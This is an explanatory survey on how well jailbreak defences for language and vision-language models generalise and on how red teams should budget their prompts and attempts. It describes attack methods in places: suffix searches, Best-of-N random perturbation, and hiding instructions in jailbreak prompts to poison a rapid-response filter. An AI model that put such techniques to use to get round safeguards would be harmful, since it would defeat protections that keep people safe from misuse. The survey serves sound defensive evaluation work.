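If all attacks work through a few shared directions, a defender can estimate those directions from a few dozen examples, just as an attacker can. Blocking those directions should stop many attacks the defender has never seen. But if the subspace they span contains many different attacks, patching only the known ones should help very little.

Both predictions follow from the same geometry. Suppose universal perturbations are random vectors from a 100-dimensional subspace, and a defender makes the network immune to ten perpendicular directions in it. A new random vector from the subspace keeps √(1 − 10/100), or about 95%, of its length outside those ten directions, so the attacker only has to make it about 5% longer to compensate. To reduce the remaining length to half the original, the defender would have to block 75 directions. Someone who knew the whole subspace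 could block all 100 at once, if the network didn't need them.

A defender can also remove just the part that the attacks share. If every pair of attacks has cosine c, each attack keeps √(1 − c) of its length afterwards, which is 95% for c = 0.1, 71% for c = 0.5 and 32% for c = 0.9. The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for GoogLeNet had cosines of at most 0.1, so this defence would remove very little of them.

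However long the remaining part is, it may have no effect on the model's answer, and only tests can show whether it does.

### Retraining on ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the patching approach on VGG-F, an early ImageNet network. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes over its training images. Each image had a 50% chance of carrying one of the ten perturbations, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image. They then repeated their original search on the retrained network.

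The new perturbation fooled the network on 76.2% of held-out images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round, with ten fresh perturbations computed for the retrained network, the rate was 80.0%, and more rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. Retraining also slightly increased the network's error rate.

The small gain fits the diversity of the perturbations, but diversity doesn't explain the second round as well. If each round removed ten weak directions out of 100, the second should have helped about as much as the first. Perhaps retraining created new weak directions while removing old ones, or perhaps the network lost its resistance to the first ten perturbations while learning to resist the next ten. Testing the old perturbations on the retrained networks would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

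The position paper *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2024) argues that developers of language models are in much the same situation. When they patch the mechanism behind a known jailbreak, many similar routes may stay open. The paper bases this argument on the history of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders have long responded to each other's moves.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

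Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tried to remove a shared weakness instead. They first checked that different jailbreaks share one by testing four kinds of attack: a suffix search, a genetic algorithm, rewriting by another language model, and a fixed set of handwritten templates. All four shifted the activations of three models away from the refusal direction, far more than expected by chance. When the researchers reset each activation's component along this direction to the average value for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

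This reset is a diagnosis, not a defence, because applying it to every prompt would push harmless requests towards refusal as well. Yu and colleagues therefore changed the training:

1. Every four training steps, run the model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute a fresh refusal direction for each layer.
2. For a share of the harmful requests, remove this direction from the activations.
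3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests as usual, with its activations unchanged.

The model has to learn to recognize harm without its most obvious signal. Training includes no jailbreak prompts, so every attack in the evaluation is new to the model.

The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Each cell gives the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests, first after ordinary training and then after the new method. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral is an open model from the French company Mistral.

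| Attack | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 28% → 13% | 58% → 17% | 55% → 12% |
| Rewriting by another model | 29% → 12% | 43% → 22% | 30% → 9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1% → 1% | 50% → 29% | 12% → 7% |
| Handwritten templates | 7% → 6% | 15% → 7% | 10% → 10% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 51% → 10% | 70% → 21% | 44% → 19% |

Suffix searches and rewriting look very different, yet the same training made both less effective on every model. This is good evidence for the prediction that one defence can cover many kinds of attack. On two models, the training was little or no better than ordinary training against handwritten templates, but those templates rarely worked on these models anyway.

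The coverage is far from complete. Suffix searches still succeeded on 12 to 17% of requests, and Yu and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings instead of adapting them to the defence. Removing the refusal direction from the activations is a strong attack on this weakness, but the models were trained to resist that attack.

Some of the suffixes that still worked made Llama 3 answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. The defender's sample was unrepresentative here, much as an attacker's is when the search set comes from one narrow topic.

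The new method's main attraction is that it takes little compute. It needs 2.5 passes through the network per training step, compared with 22 for two rival methods that look for harmful changes to token vectors or activations, and about 2,570 for one that runs suffix searches during training. On Llama 3, the two 22-pass methods did slightly better against suffix searches, at 9% and 12%, but left the model much weaker when the refusal direction was missing.

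The models lost little usefulness. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 65.9% to 65.2%. Mistral answered 88% of harmless requests that look dangerous, down from 92%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

### Damping the suffix's route

Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence on their finding that suffixes act through the template tokens. It takes the contributions that attention carries from the user's text to those tokens and shrinks the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. The defence works without training and without identifying which part of the prompt is the suffix.

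They tested damping on 1,500 jailbreak prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the defence. Damping cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. MMLU scores fell by a point or less, and scores on an instruction-following test by 1 to 2 points.

So a tiny share of the attention contributions carries most of the effect of these suffixes, and weakening that share hardly affects ordinary requests. But all the attack prompts came from one family, and the researchers made the suffixes before adding the defence. A search on the damped model might find suffixes that work through many weaker contributions, which the 1% rule would miss. The prefixes that Eddoubi and colleagues studied often succeeded while attention stayed on the request, so the defence may work less well against them too.

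### From one kind of harm to four others

Vision-language models give a cleaner test of coverage across topics. Adding an image to a harmful request can make such a model comply when it would refuse the text alone. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the model's activations that accounts for much of this effect. To get the direction, they averaged the activations for 50 requests that had jailbroken the model and subtracted the average for 50 that it had refused.

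At each layer, their defence compares the activation for the full prompt with the activation for the text alone. The difference, Δ, is the shift that the image causes. If d is the jailbreak direction, scaled to length one, and Δ·d exceeds 0.2‖Δ‖, the defence changes the activation h to

h − (Δ·d)d

The rest of the shift stays, so the model can still use the information in the image. Shifts caused by harmless images usually fall below the threshold.

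Wei and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each of five kinds of harm, with 50 jailbroken and 50 refused samples each time, and tested it only on the other four. The model was LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters:

| Harm tested | No defence | Directions from the other four kinds of harm | Direction from the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 77% | 4–6% | 4% |
| Financial harm | 91% | 20–25% | 23% |
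| Privacy violations | 85% | 11–14% | 11% |
| Self-harm | 80% | 8–11% | 9% |
| Violence | 92% | 13–15% | 14% |

A direction from one topic works about as well as one from all topics. Financial harm remains the hardest to stop whichever direction the defender uses, so sampling too few topics isn't why some attacks still succeed. More examples would help little, and the defender would need another direction.

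The direction also changes behaviour on its own. Adding it to the activations of refused requests turned 68 to 80% of them into jailbreaks, depending on the strength, while a random direction of the same size did so for at most 1.6%.

Coverage across attack methods was less even. Wei and colleagues estimated the direction from requests whose text was openly harmful. On LLaVA-1.5, a defence based on this direction cut the success of five attacks that transform, optimize or shuffle the input from 64–85% to 9–15%. When the text was harmless and the harmful content was only in the image, attack success on one dataset fell less, from 67% to 35%.

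They also let an attacker search with full knowledge of the defence. The attack was a universal patch covering the top quarter of every image, optimized on 100 requests. A patch made in the ordinary way worked on 79% of them without the defence and 12% with it. The best of three patches designed to evade the defence worked on 14%.

This is a more demanding test than the attention defence received, and the 79% shows that the search works on an unprotected model. But the test covered only one search method on one model, and it used the same 100 requests for both the search and the evaluation. A better search might find a stronger patch.

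The defence hardly affects performance on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't address text-only attacks. There was little room for improvement on Qwen3-VL, a newer model, because openly harmful requests with images succeeded only 2 to 7% of the time without the defence.

### A filter from one example of each attack

These defences all change what happens inside the model. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter on attacks as they appear. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a filter learns from a handful of attacks.

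Their benchmark has six families of attack:

- rewriting by another model
- nesting the request in a fictional or technical task
- telling the model to change its rules
- filling the prompt with example conversations
- steering a conversation gradually towards the request
- writing the request in code

The defender sees one successful attack from each family. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests. The defender trains the filter on these imitations together with harmless requests.

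Both tests use new harmful requests. The first uses attack variants that the defender saw, and the second uses an unseen variant of each family, such as a different code or a longer series of example conversations. Averaged over three chatbots, the best filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the familiar variants and more than 15 for the unseen ones.

The averages combine attack families, and variants in some families stay much closer to the original attack than variants in others. Adding more example conversations barely changes an attack, while switching to a new code can leave almost no text in common with the original. A developer who expects mainly one family of attack should therefore look at that family's rate rather than the average.

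The imitations supply much of what the filter learns. Over both tests combined, the average attack success rate was 12% when the defender trained only on the observed attacks and about 1.3% with all the imitations. One example is enough partly because the model that writes the imitations can already vary a prompt in many ways.

The type of filter also affects what it learns. Peng and colleagues found that a filter that matches text patterns also cut the success of familiar variants more than 15-fold after one example per family. But it did much worse than the trained filter on unseen variants, presumably because a new variant can use the same trick with different wording.

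None of these tests left a whole family out of the defender's examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would handle a seventh kind of attack. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained often failed on attack methods missing from their training data, which is a reason for caution. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the filter adapts might design attacks to evade it. They also note that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than cases in which a single answer could cause serious harm.

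These filters learn from very few examples, which is a risk when an attacker can supply some of them. According to *Rapid Poison*, a later paper, developers use the framework in production, including in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against catastrophic misuse. The paper found that an attacker can hide instructions in a jailbreak prompt, and the model that writes the imitations may follow them, which puts corrupted examples into the filter's training set. When 1% of the data was corrupted this way, the filter misjudged nearly all the inputs the attacker had targeted. The attacker could make it block harmless requests with a chosen feature, or let through jailbreaks that contained a chosen trigger, even jailbreaks from families the filter had trained on.

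### Does defence need more data than attack?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a case in which a developer needs far more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Each input is a list of d numbers from one of two classes:

x = yθ + noise

Here y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most about a small constant times d^(1/4).

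One labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. The developer multiplies the example by its label to get a rough estimate of θ, then checks whether a new input points the same way. The estimate is very noisy, but its errors mostly cancel on a new input, as they do when an attacker averages weak directions.

An attacker who may change every number by up to ε can stop the errors from cancelling by making each change go against the sign of the estimate, so that all the errors add up. Averaging more examples makes the errors smaller. For changes that aren't tiny, robustness takes on the order of ε²√d examples, where √d is about 390 for an ImageNet photograph.

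Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better than this. Their proof uses a single fixed perturbation for each class, so the attack is universal within each class. The attacker estimates θ from the same examples as the developer, subtracts the estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only those examples. If the estimate is within the cap of ε, every classifier trained on the examples does no better than guessing.

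In this model, an attacker can find a universal attack from a small sample, but a developer can't train a robust classifier from the same sample. The sample lacks the information the developer needs, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

The theorem compares two goals of a developer, so it doesn't show that defenders always need √d times as many examples as attackers. The result also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues study a second case, in which every number in the input is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. A similar step greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

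The CIFAR-10 photographs do show a gap like the one in the theorem. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on perturbed images. It withstood attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of new ones, although it classified 87% of unaltered new images correctly.

The theorem also assumes that the developer starts with only the examples. The defences for language models start with a model that already represents harm and refusal, so they can use 50 or 100 examples to locate a direction instead of learning one. The theorem does not contradict the results of Wei and colleagues.

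For language models, attackers and defenders seem to need similar numbers of examples, but the defender has more to achieve. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through. The attacker can try 50 suffixes and keep the best, while the defender has to stop all 50 and keep the model useful. If the weak directions are also the ones a network uses to perform its task, as Jetley and colleagues argue for image classifiers, the defender can't remove them entirely. The attacker can also wait to see the defence before choosing an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and broke them all, although most had reported near-zero attack success against fixed or weak attacks.

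### What a claim of coverage should report

Nobody can list all possible attacks, so nobody can measure coverage directly. Developers can measure how a defence copes with three kinds of novelty, and the defences in this section differ in which of them their developers tested:

| Defence | Unseen attack families | Unseen topics | Newly searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on ten perturbations | No | Not applicable | Yes, 76% succeed |
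| Training without the refusal direction | Yes, four | New requests, topics not separated | Yes, but with default settings |
| Attention damping | No | New requests, topics not separated | No |
| Vision-language direction | Yes, several image attacks | Yes, four kinds of harm | Yes, one patch attack |
| Filter from one example per family | Unseen variants only | New requests, topics not separated | No |

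The developer should leave out one attack family while building the defence, test the defence on that family, and repeat this for each family. The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts 34 attacks into seven types, which could serve as a starting list. They warn that two attacks with the same success rate may exploit different weaknesses and need different defences, so a single average over all families isn't enough. The family the defence handles worst matters most, because an attacker will choose it.

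Results should also be broken down by topic. An average over the five kinds of harm in the vision-language test would hide that financial requests got through about five times as often as requests about harming animals.

Someone who knows the defence should search for new attacks, whether the search is automated or run as a bounty. A low success rate means little unless the report also states how much effort went into the search and whether the same search succeeds on the unprotected model. For a universal attack, the report should give the success rate on both the search set and held-out inputs. If only the held-out rate is low, the defence may have removed what the inputs had in common without stopping attacks made for one input at a time.

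A filter that blocks everything has perfect coverage, so a claim about coverage also needs the filter's refusal rate on harmless requests, measured on a different collection from the one used in training. Peng and colleagues used conversations from the same public collection to train their filter and to measure this rate, and they acknowledge that doing so probably helped keep the rate low.

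## How many prompts and attempts should a red team budget?

A red team should use little of its budget on the requests it searches with, and much more on finding distinct attacks and testing them on requests left out of the search. Searches on 10 or 25 requests have often found attacks that work on many others. But a test on 10 requests can make a mediocre attack look excellent, and even a thorough test of four attacks reveals little about a fifth. The number of attempts per request also matters, because a model that refuses once may comply on the hundredth try.

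### More attacks or more requests

Suppose a red team can afford 400 test runs and wants to know how often a certain kind of attack succeeds. It could test 4 attacks on 100 requests each, or 20 attacks on 20 requests each. Results from the same attack tend to be alike, because a strong attack succeeds on most requests and a weak one on few. If ρ is the correlation between two results of the same attack, K attacks on m requests each have an effective sample size of

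Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With ρ = 0.3, the same 400 runs can be worth very different amounts:

| Attacks | Requests per attack | Effective sample size | Margin of error at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 13 | ±27 points |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | ±13 points |
| 100 | 4 | 211 | ±7 points |

A correlation of 0.3 would arise, for example, if half of the attacks worked on 23% of requests and the other half on 77%. Even with unlimited requests, the four attacks in the first design give only as much information as 4/0.3, or about 13, independent trials.

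Developing a new attack usually costs far more than another test run, so testing 100 attacks on four requests each is rarely the best use of money. If developing an attack costs as much as c test runs, testing each attack on √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) requests gives the most accurate estimate for a fixed budget. With ρ = 0.3, that is about 15 requests if an attack costs as much as 100 runs and 48 if it costs as much as 1,000.

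The attacks also have to differ from one another. According to Xu and colleagues, most jailbreaks still rely on human-guided strategies that reuse fixed patterns. Twenty rewordings of one role-play prompt may test little more than a single version would.

Requests cause a similar problem if some are harder than others and every attack is tested on the same ones. If results on the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the 20-by-20 design gives as much information as 47 independent trials instead of 60. Testing each attack on its own random requests avoids this loss, but makes it harder to compare two attacks directly.

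*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) used 60 of 100 requests to develop an attack and held out 40 for testing, with the same mix of categories in both sets. A success rate of 50% on 40 requests has a margin of error of about 15 points. Searching on 25 requests and testing on 75 would reduce the margin to 11 points. The paper's kind of attack may need more examples than a search for a single string, but for suffixes the more precise test seems worth the smaller search set.

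### A lucky winner and an empty result

Red teams usually report their best attack, and the best score out of many is partly luck. Suppose 100 attacks each truly work on half of all requests, and the team scores each one on ten. A given attack has a 1.1% chance of succeeding on nine or ten of them. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.011)^100 ≈ 66%

The team would then probably report a success rate of 90% or more for an attack that works half the time. With 25 requests per attack, the chance that any of the 100 attacks scores that high falls to about 0.1%, but the best would still typically score around 75%. Retesting only the top-scoring attack on 100 fresh requests gives a margin of error of about 10 points and takes far fewer requests than testing every candidate on 100.

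If a red team runs 300 independent trials without a success, the true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. In general, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after n trials with no successes is about 3/n.

The trials are rarely independent, though. If the 300 runs came from 15 attacks on 20 requests each, and results from the same attack have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 45 independent trials, and the limit rises to 6.5%. Even the 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample, so a red team that tried only suffixes can't put any limit on how often role-play prompts succeed.

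A success rate below 1% may also understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### One attempt, a hundred or ten thousand

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, making small random changes to the text each time. They counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, a single unaltered attempt broke 0.6% of the requests. With random changes, 100 attempts per request broke 41% and 10,000 broke 78%.

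These are not universal attacks, because each request gets its own random changes. The models are also old by now, so the shape of the curve matters more than the rates. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N attempts roughly follows a power law:

−ln(success rate) = aN^(−b)

The two Claude figures give b ≈ 0.28, so ten times as many attempts cut the left-hand side roughly in half. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points and were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

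Success grows slowly because requests differ widely in their chance of breaking, and the easy ones break early and leave the hard ones. If every request had the same chance, success would approach 100% much faster. Later researchers cite *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) for the result that averaging over unequal success rates can produce such power laws.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a cheaper forecast. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of unbroken requests then shrinks according to

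unbroken after N attempts ≈ (unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of breaking. If 40% of all requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method had an error of 12 points because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. The formula also needed few requests. In a separate comparison, its error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

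Their results also show why a single attempt can mislead a red team about which attack is stronger. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt, but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the generator.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In the five open language models it analyzes, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, so the last unbroken requests break sooner than a fixed power law predicts. That would explain why some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Biroli's statistical model has five parameters, and when fitted to at most 100 variations per request, it predicted results at 10,000. It treats a request that never broke in testing as one that has not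 broken yet. Most of the experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, and the statistical model doesn't cover searches that learn from earlier attempts.

The disagreement matters to a red team mainly in long extrapolations. Results from both methods suggest that about 100 attempts per request are enough for a useful forecast at 1,000 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) got more accurate forecasts from a fixed budget by concentrating attempts on the harder problems instead of spreading them evenly.

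### What repeated attempts can hide

Repeating an attempt helps only if the result can differ. If a fixed prompt always gets the same answer, 10,000 attempts reveal no more than one does. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variation must come from randomness in the prompt or in the model and its defences.

More attempts also give an automated judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If it misjudges 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, then after 100 attempts it will have recorded a false success on 63% of the requests that the model never answered harmfully. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every apparent success by hand.

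The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests seemed to succeed on 100% of them when the judge checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* found through human evaluation that automated judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, to more than three times the human figure. A red team that cuts human review to pay for more test runs may therefore get less accurate results.

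An attack that succeeds after many attempts is not necessarily reliable. When Hughes and colleagues reran prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. A report on a universal attack should therefore give its success rate on one attempt and after a stated number of attempts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that passes 1,000 test queries may still fail when millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from tests in which they don't occur. Instead of recording whether each query fails once, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour:

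1. Estimate this probability p for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such high scores are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

With 1,000 queries, the team can observe the growth from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. It can then extend the line to predict the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query out of 100,000.

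Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were that close and the average error was about 50-fold, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

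Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also used the forecasts to decide how to divide a red team's budget between two models that write attack queries, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other. The forecasts picked the better option only 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the probabilities reached by the two options differed more than 100-fold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They can help a team avoid a large mistake, but they aren't precise enough for fine adjustments.

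The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. A new kind of jailbreak violates both assumptions. The method predicts that some query will fail, but it doesn't identify that query or show whether the same attack works on other requests.

Collecting examples of rare failures still takes many model runs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour with few runs. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples answers until some show the behaviour, then trains the model on those.

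### Paying people to find a universal jailbreak

Developers of frontier models also use human testers to look for universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a large test by Anthropic of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in one domain. It uses this definition because a non-expert planning to make a weapon would need correct answers to many different questions.

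Anthropic invited 405 people and estimates that 183 actively participated, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and participants could usually revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

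None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine got answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the answers had to match the full detail of an unguarded model, no report got more than five. The nine reports would count as universal on these questions under the looser definition in the first section, failure on most inputs. But Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, by making the questions more innocent or the answers very long, so many of the answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

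Only four reports answered the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so replacing two or three questions could change the outcome. The tested system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later systems with eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it answers all eight:

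| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system, with a probe and a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate rests on a single finding, which is weak evidence. If the system were no safer than the first one in the table, the 14 findings would still split at least this favourably to it about 15% of the time. That calculation treats the findings as independent, which if anything makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The production test made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so most must have been small variations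 or automated runs, and there were far fewer distinct ideas than attempts.

For the third system, failing to find a universal jailbreak proved little about whether one existed. The programme found none in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside it found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Those experts could try attacks that the programme's participants had not.

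In these tests, participants develop an attack on the same questions used to judge it. If an attack not tuned to the questions succeeded on all ten, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate on similar questions was at least 74%. The figure is 69% for eight questions and 55% for the five in OpenAI's bounty. Participants do tune their attacks, so a winning attack might do worse on other questions, although the evidence on small search sets suggests that the drop is often modest. Requiring success on every question also excludes many strong attacks, since one that works on 80% of questions has only an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten.

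### Measuring hours instead of successes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. The government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes one as "a general way of getting round a model's safety rules". This definition is looser than a criterion based on a fixed number of questions, so AISI's results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

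*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to break a model rose about 40-fold between two generations six months apart, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, also reports that the team eventually broke every system it tested, and that biological misuse took 5 hours while other harmful content took 10 minutes. A short test could therefore make the same model seem safe on one topic and unsafe on another.

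In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI also says that joint tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to achieve universal jailbreaks.

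Time to success avoids the problem of a test that ends with no findings, but it depends on who is searching. An attack that takes an experienced government team seven hours to find could take a newcomer weeks, while someone who has already broken a similar model might need much less time. The dollar prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are easier to compare across models because the researchers tested all four under identical conditions.

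### A sample budget

Suppose a red team wants to know whether any attack it can devise gets a chatbot to answer at least half of the harmful requests in one domain. It has 135 requests covering at least five topics. One possible plan is:

| Part | Size | Test runs | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 requests | Depends on the method | Attacks that don't depend on one request or topic |
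| Distinct attacks | 60, from several families | None | A 95% chance of including an effective attack, if 5% of attacks are effective |
| Screening | 10 new requests for each attack | 600 | Keeps about 95% of attacks that work on half of requests and drops 99% of those that work on 5% |
| Final test | 100 new requests for each of the five best attacks | 500 | Each success rate to within about 10 points |
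| Repeated attempts | 100 on each of 40 test requests, best attack only | 4,000 | A forecast of success after 1,000 attempts |
| Human review | Every apparent success in the final test | None | Protection against a lenient judge |

In screening, an attack passes if it succeeds on at least three of its ten requests. If none of the 60 attacks passes, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of attacks like these are effective. If the team had used the same 600 runs to test six attacks on 100 requests each, and 5% of such attacks were effective, the chance of including an effective one would have been only 26%.

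Most of the test runs are repeated attempts, which are cheap. Hughes and colleagues paid $9 for an experiment on GPT-4o that made up to 100 attempts per request and succeeded on half of the requests. The 60 attacks are likely to cost the most because people have to think of them. A team with less money could drop the repeated attempts first and report the success rate for one attempt.

Little evidence supports several of the plan's assumptions. Nobody knows what share of possible attacks is effective, so the 5% reflects how rare a weakness the team wants to detect. The calculation also treats the 60 attacks as a random sample, but people on the same team read the same papers and have similar ideas. The correlation of 0.3 used earlier is an illustration, and a team should replace it with an estimate from its own screening results.

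The search set size of 25 is based mainly on experiments with small open models, and a larger set may not help against a frontier system. Screening with one attempt per request could discard an attack that starts weak but improves with repeated attempts, as random text changes did on GPT-4.1-mini. The forecast for 1,000 attempts comes from methods that vary the prompt for each attempt, and nobody seems to have tested it on a fixed universal attack, where only the model's randomness changes the result.

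The largest gap in these calculations is that they leave out attackers who adapt. They cover only the attacks the team tried on the system as it was at the time, and attackers who study a defence have often broken it after it passed fixed tests. A team can reserve part of its budget for a second round, in which new people who know the defence start from the attacks that came closest to working, but no study shows how much to reserve.
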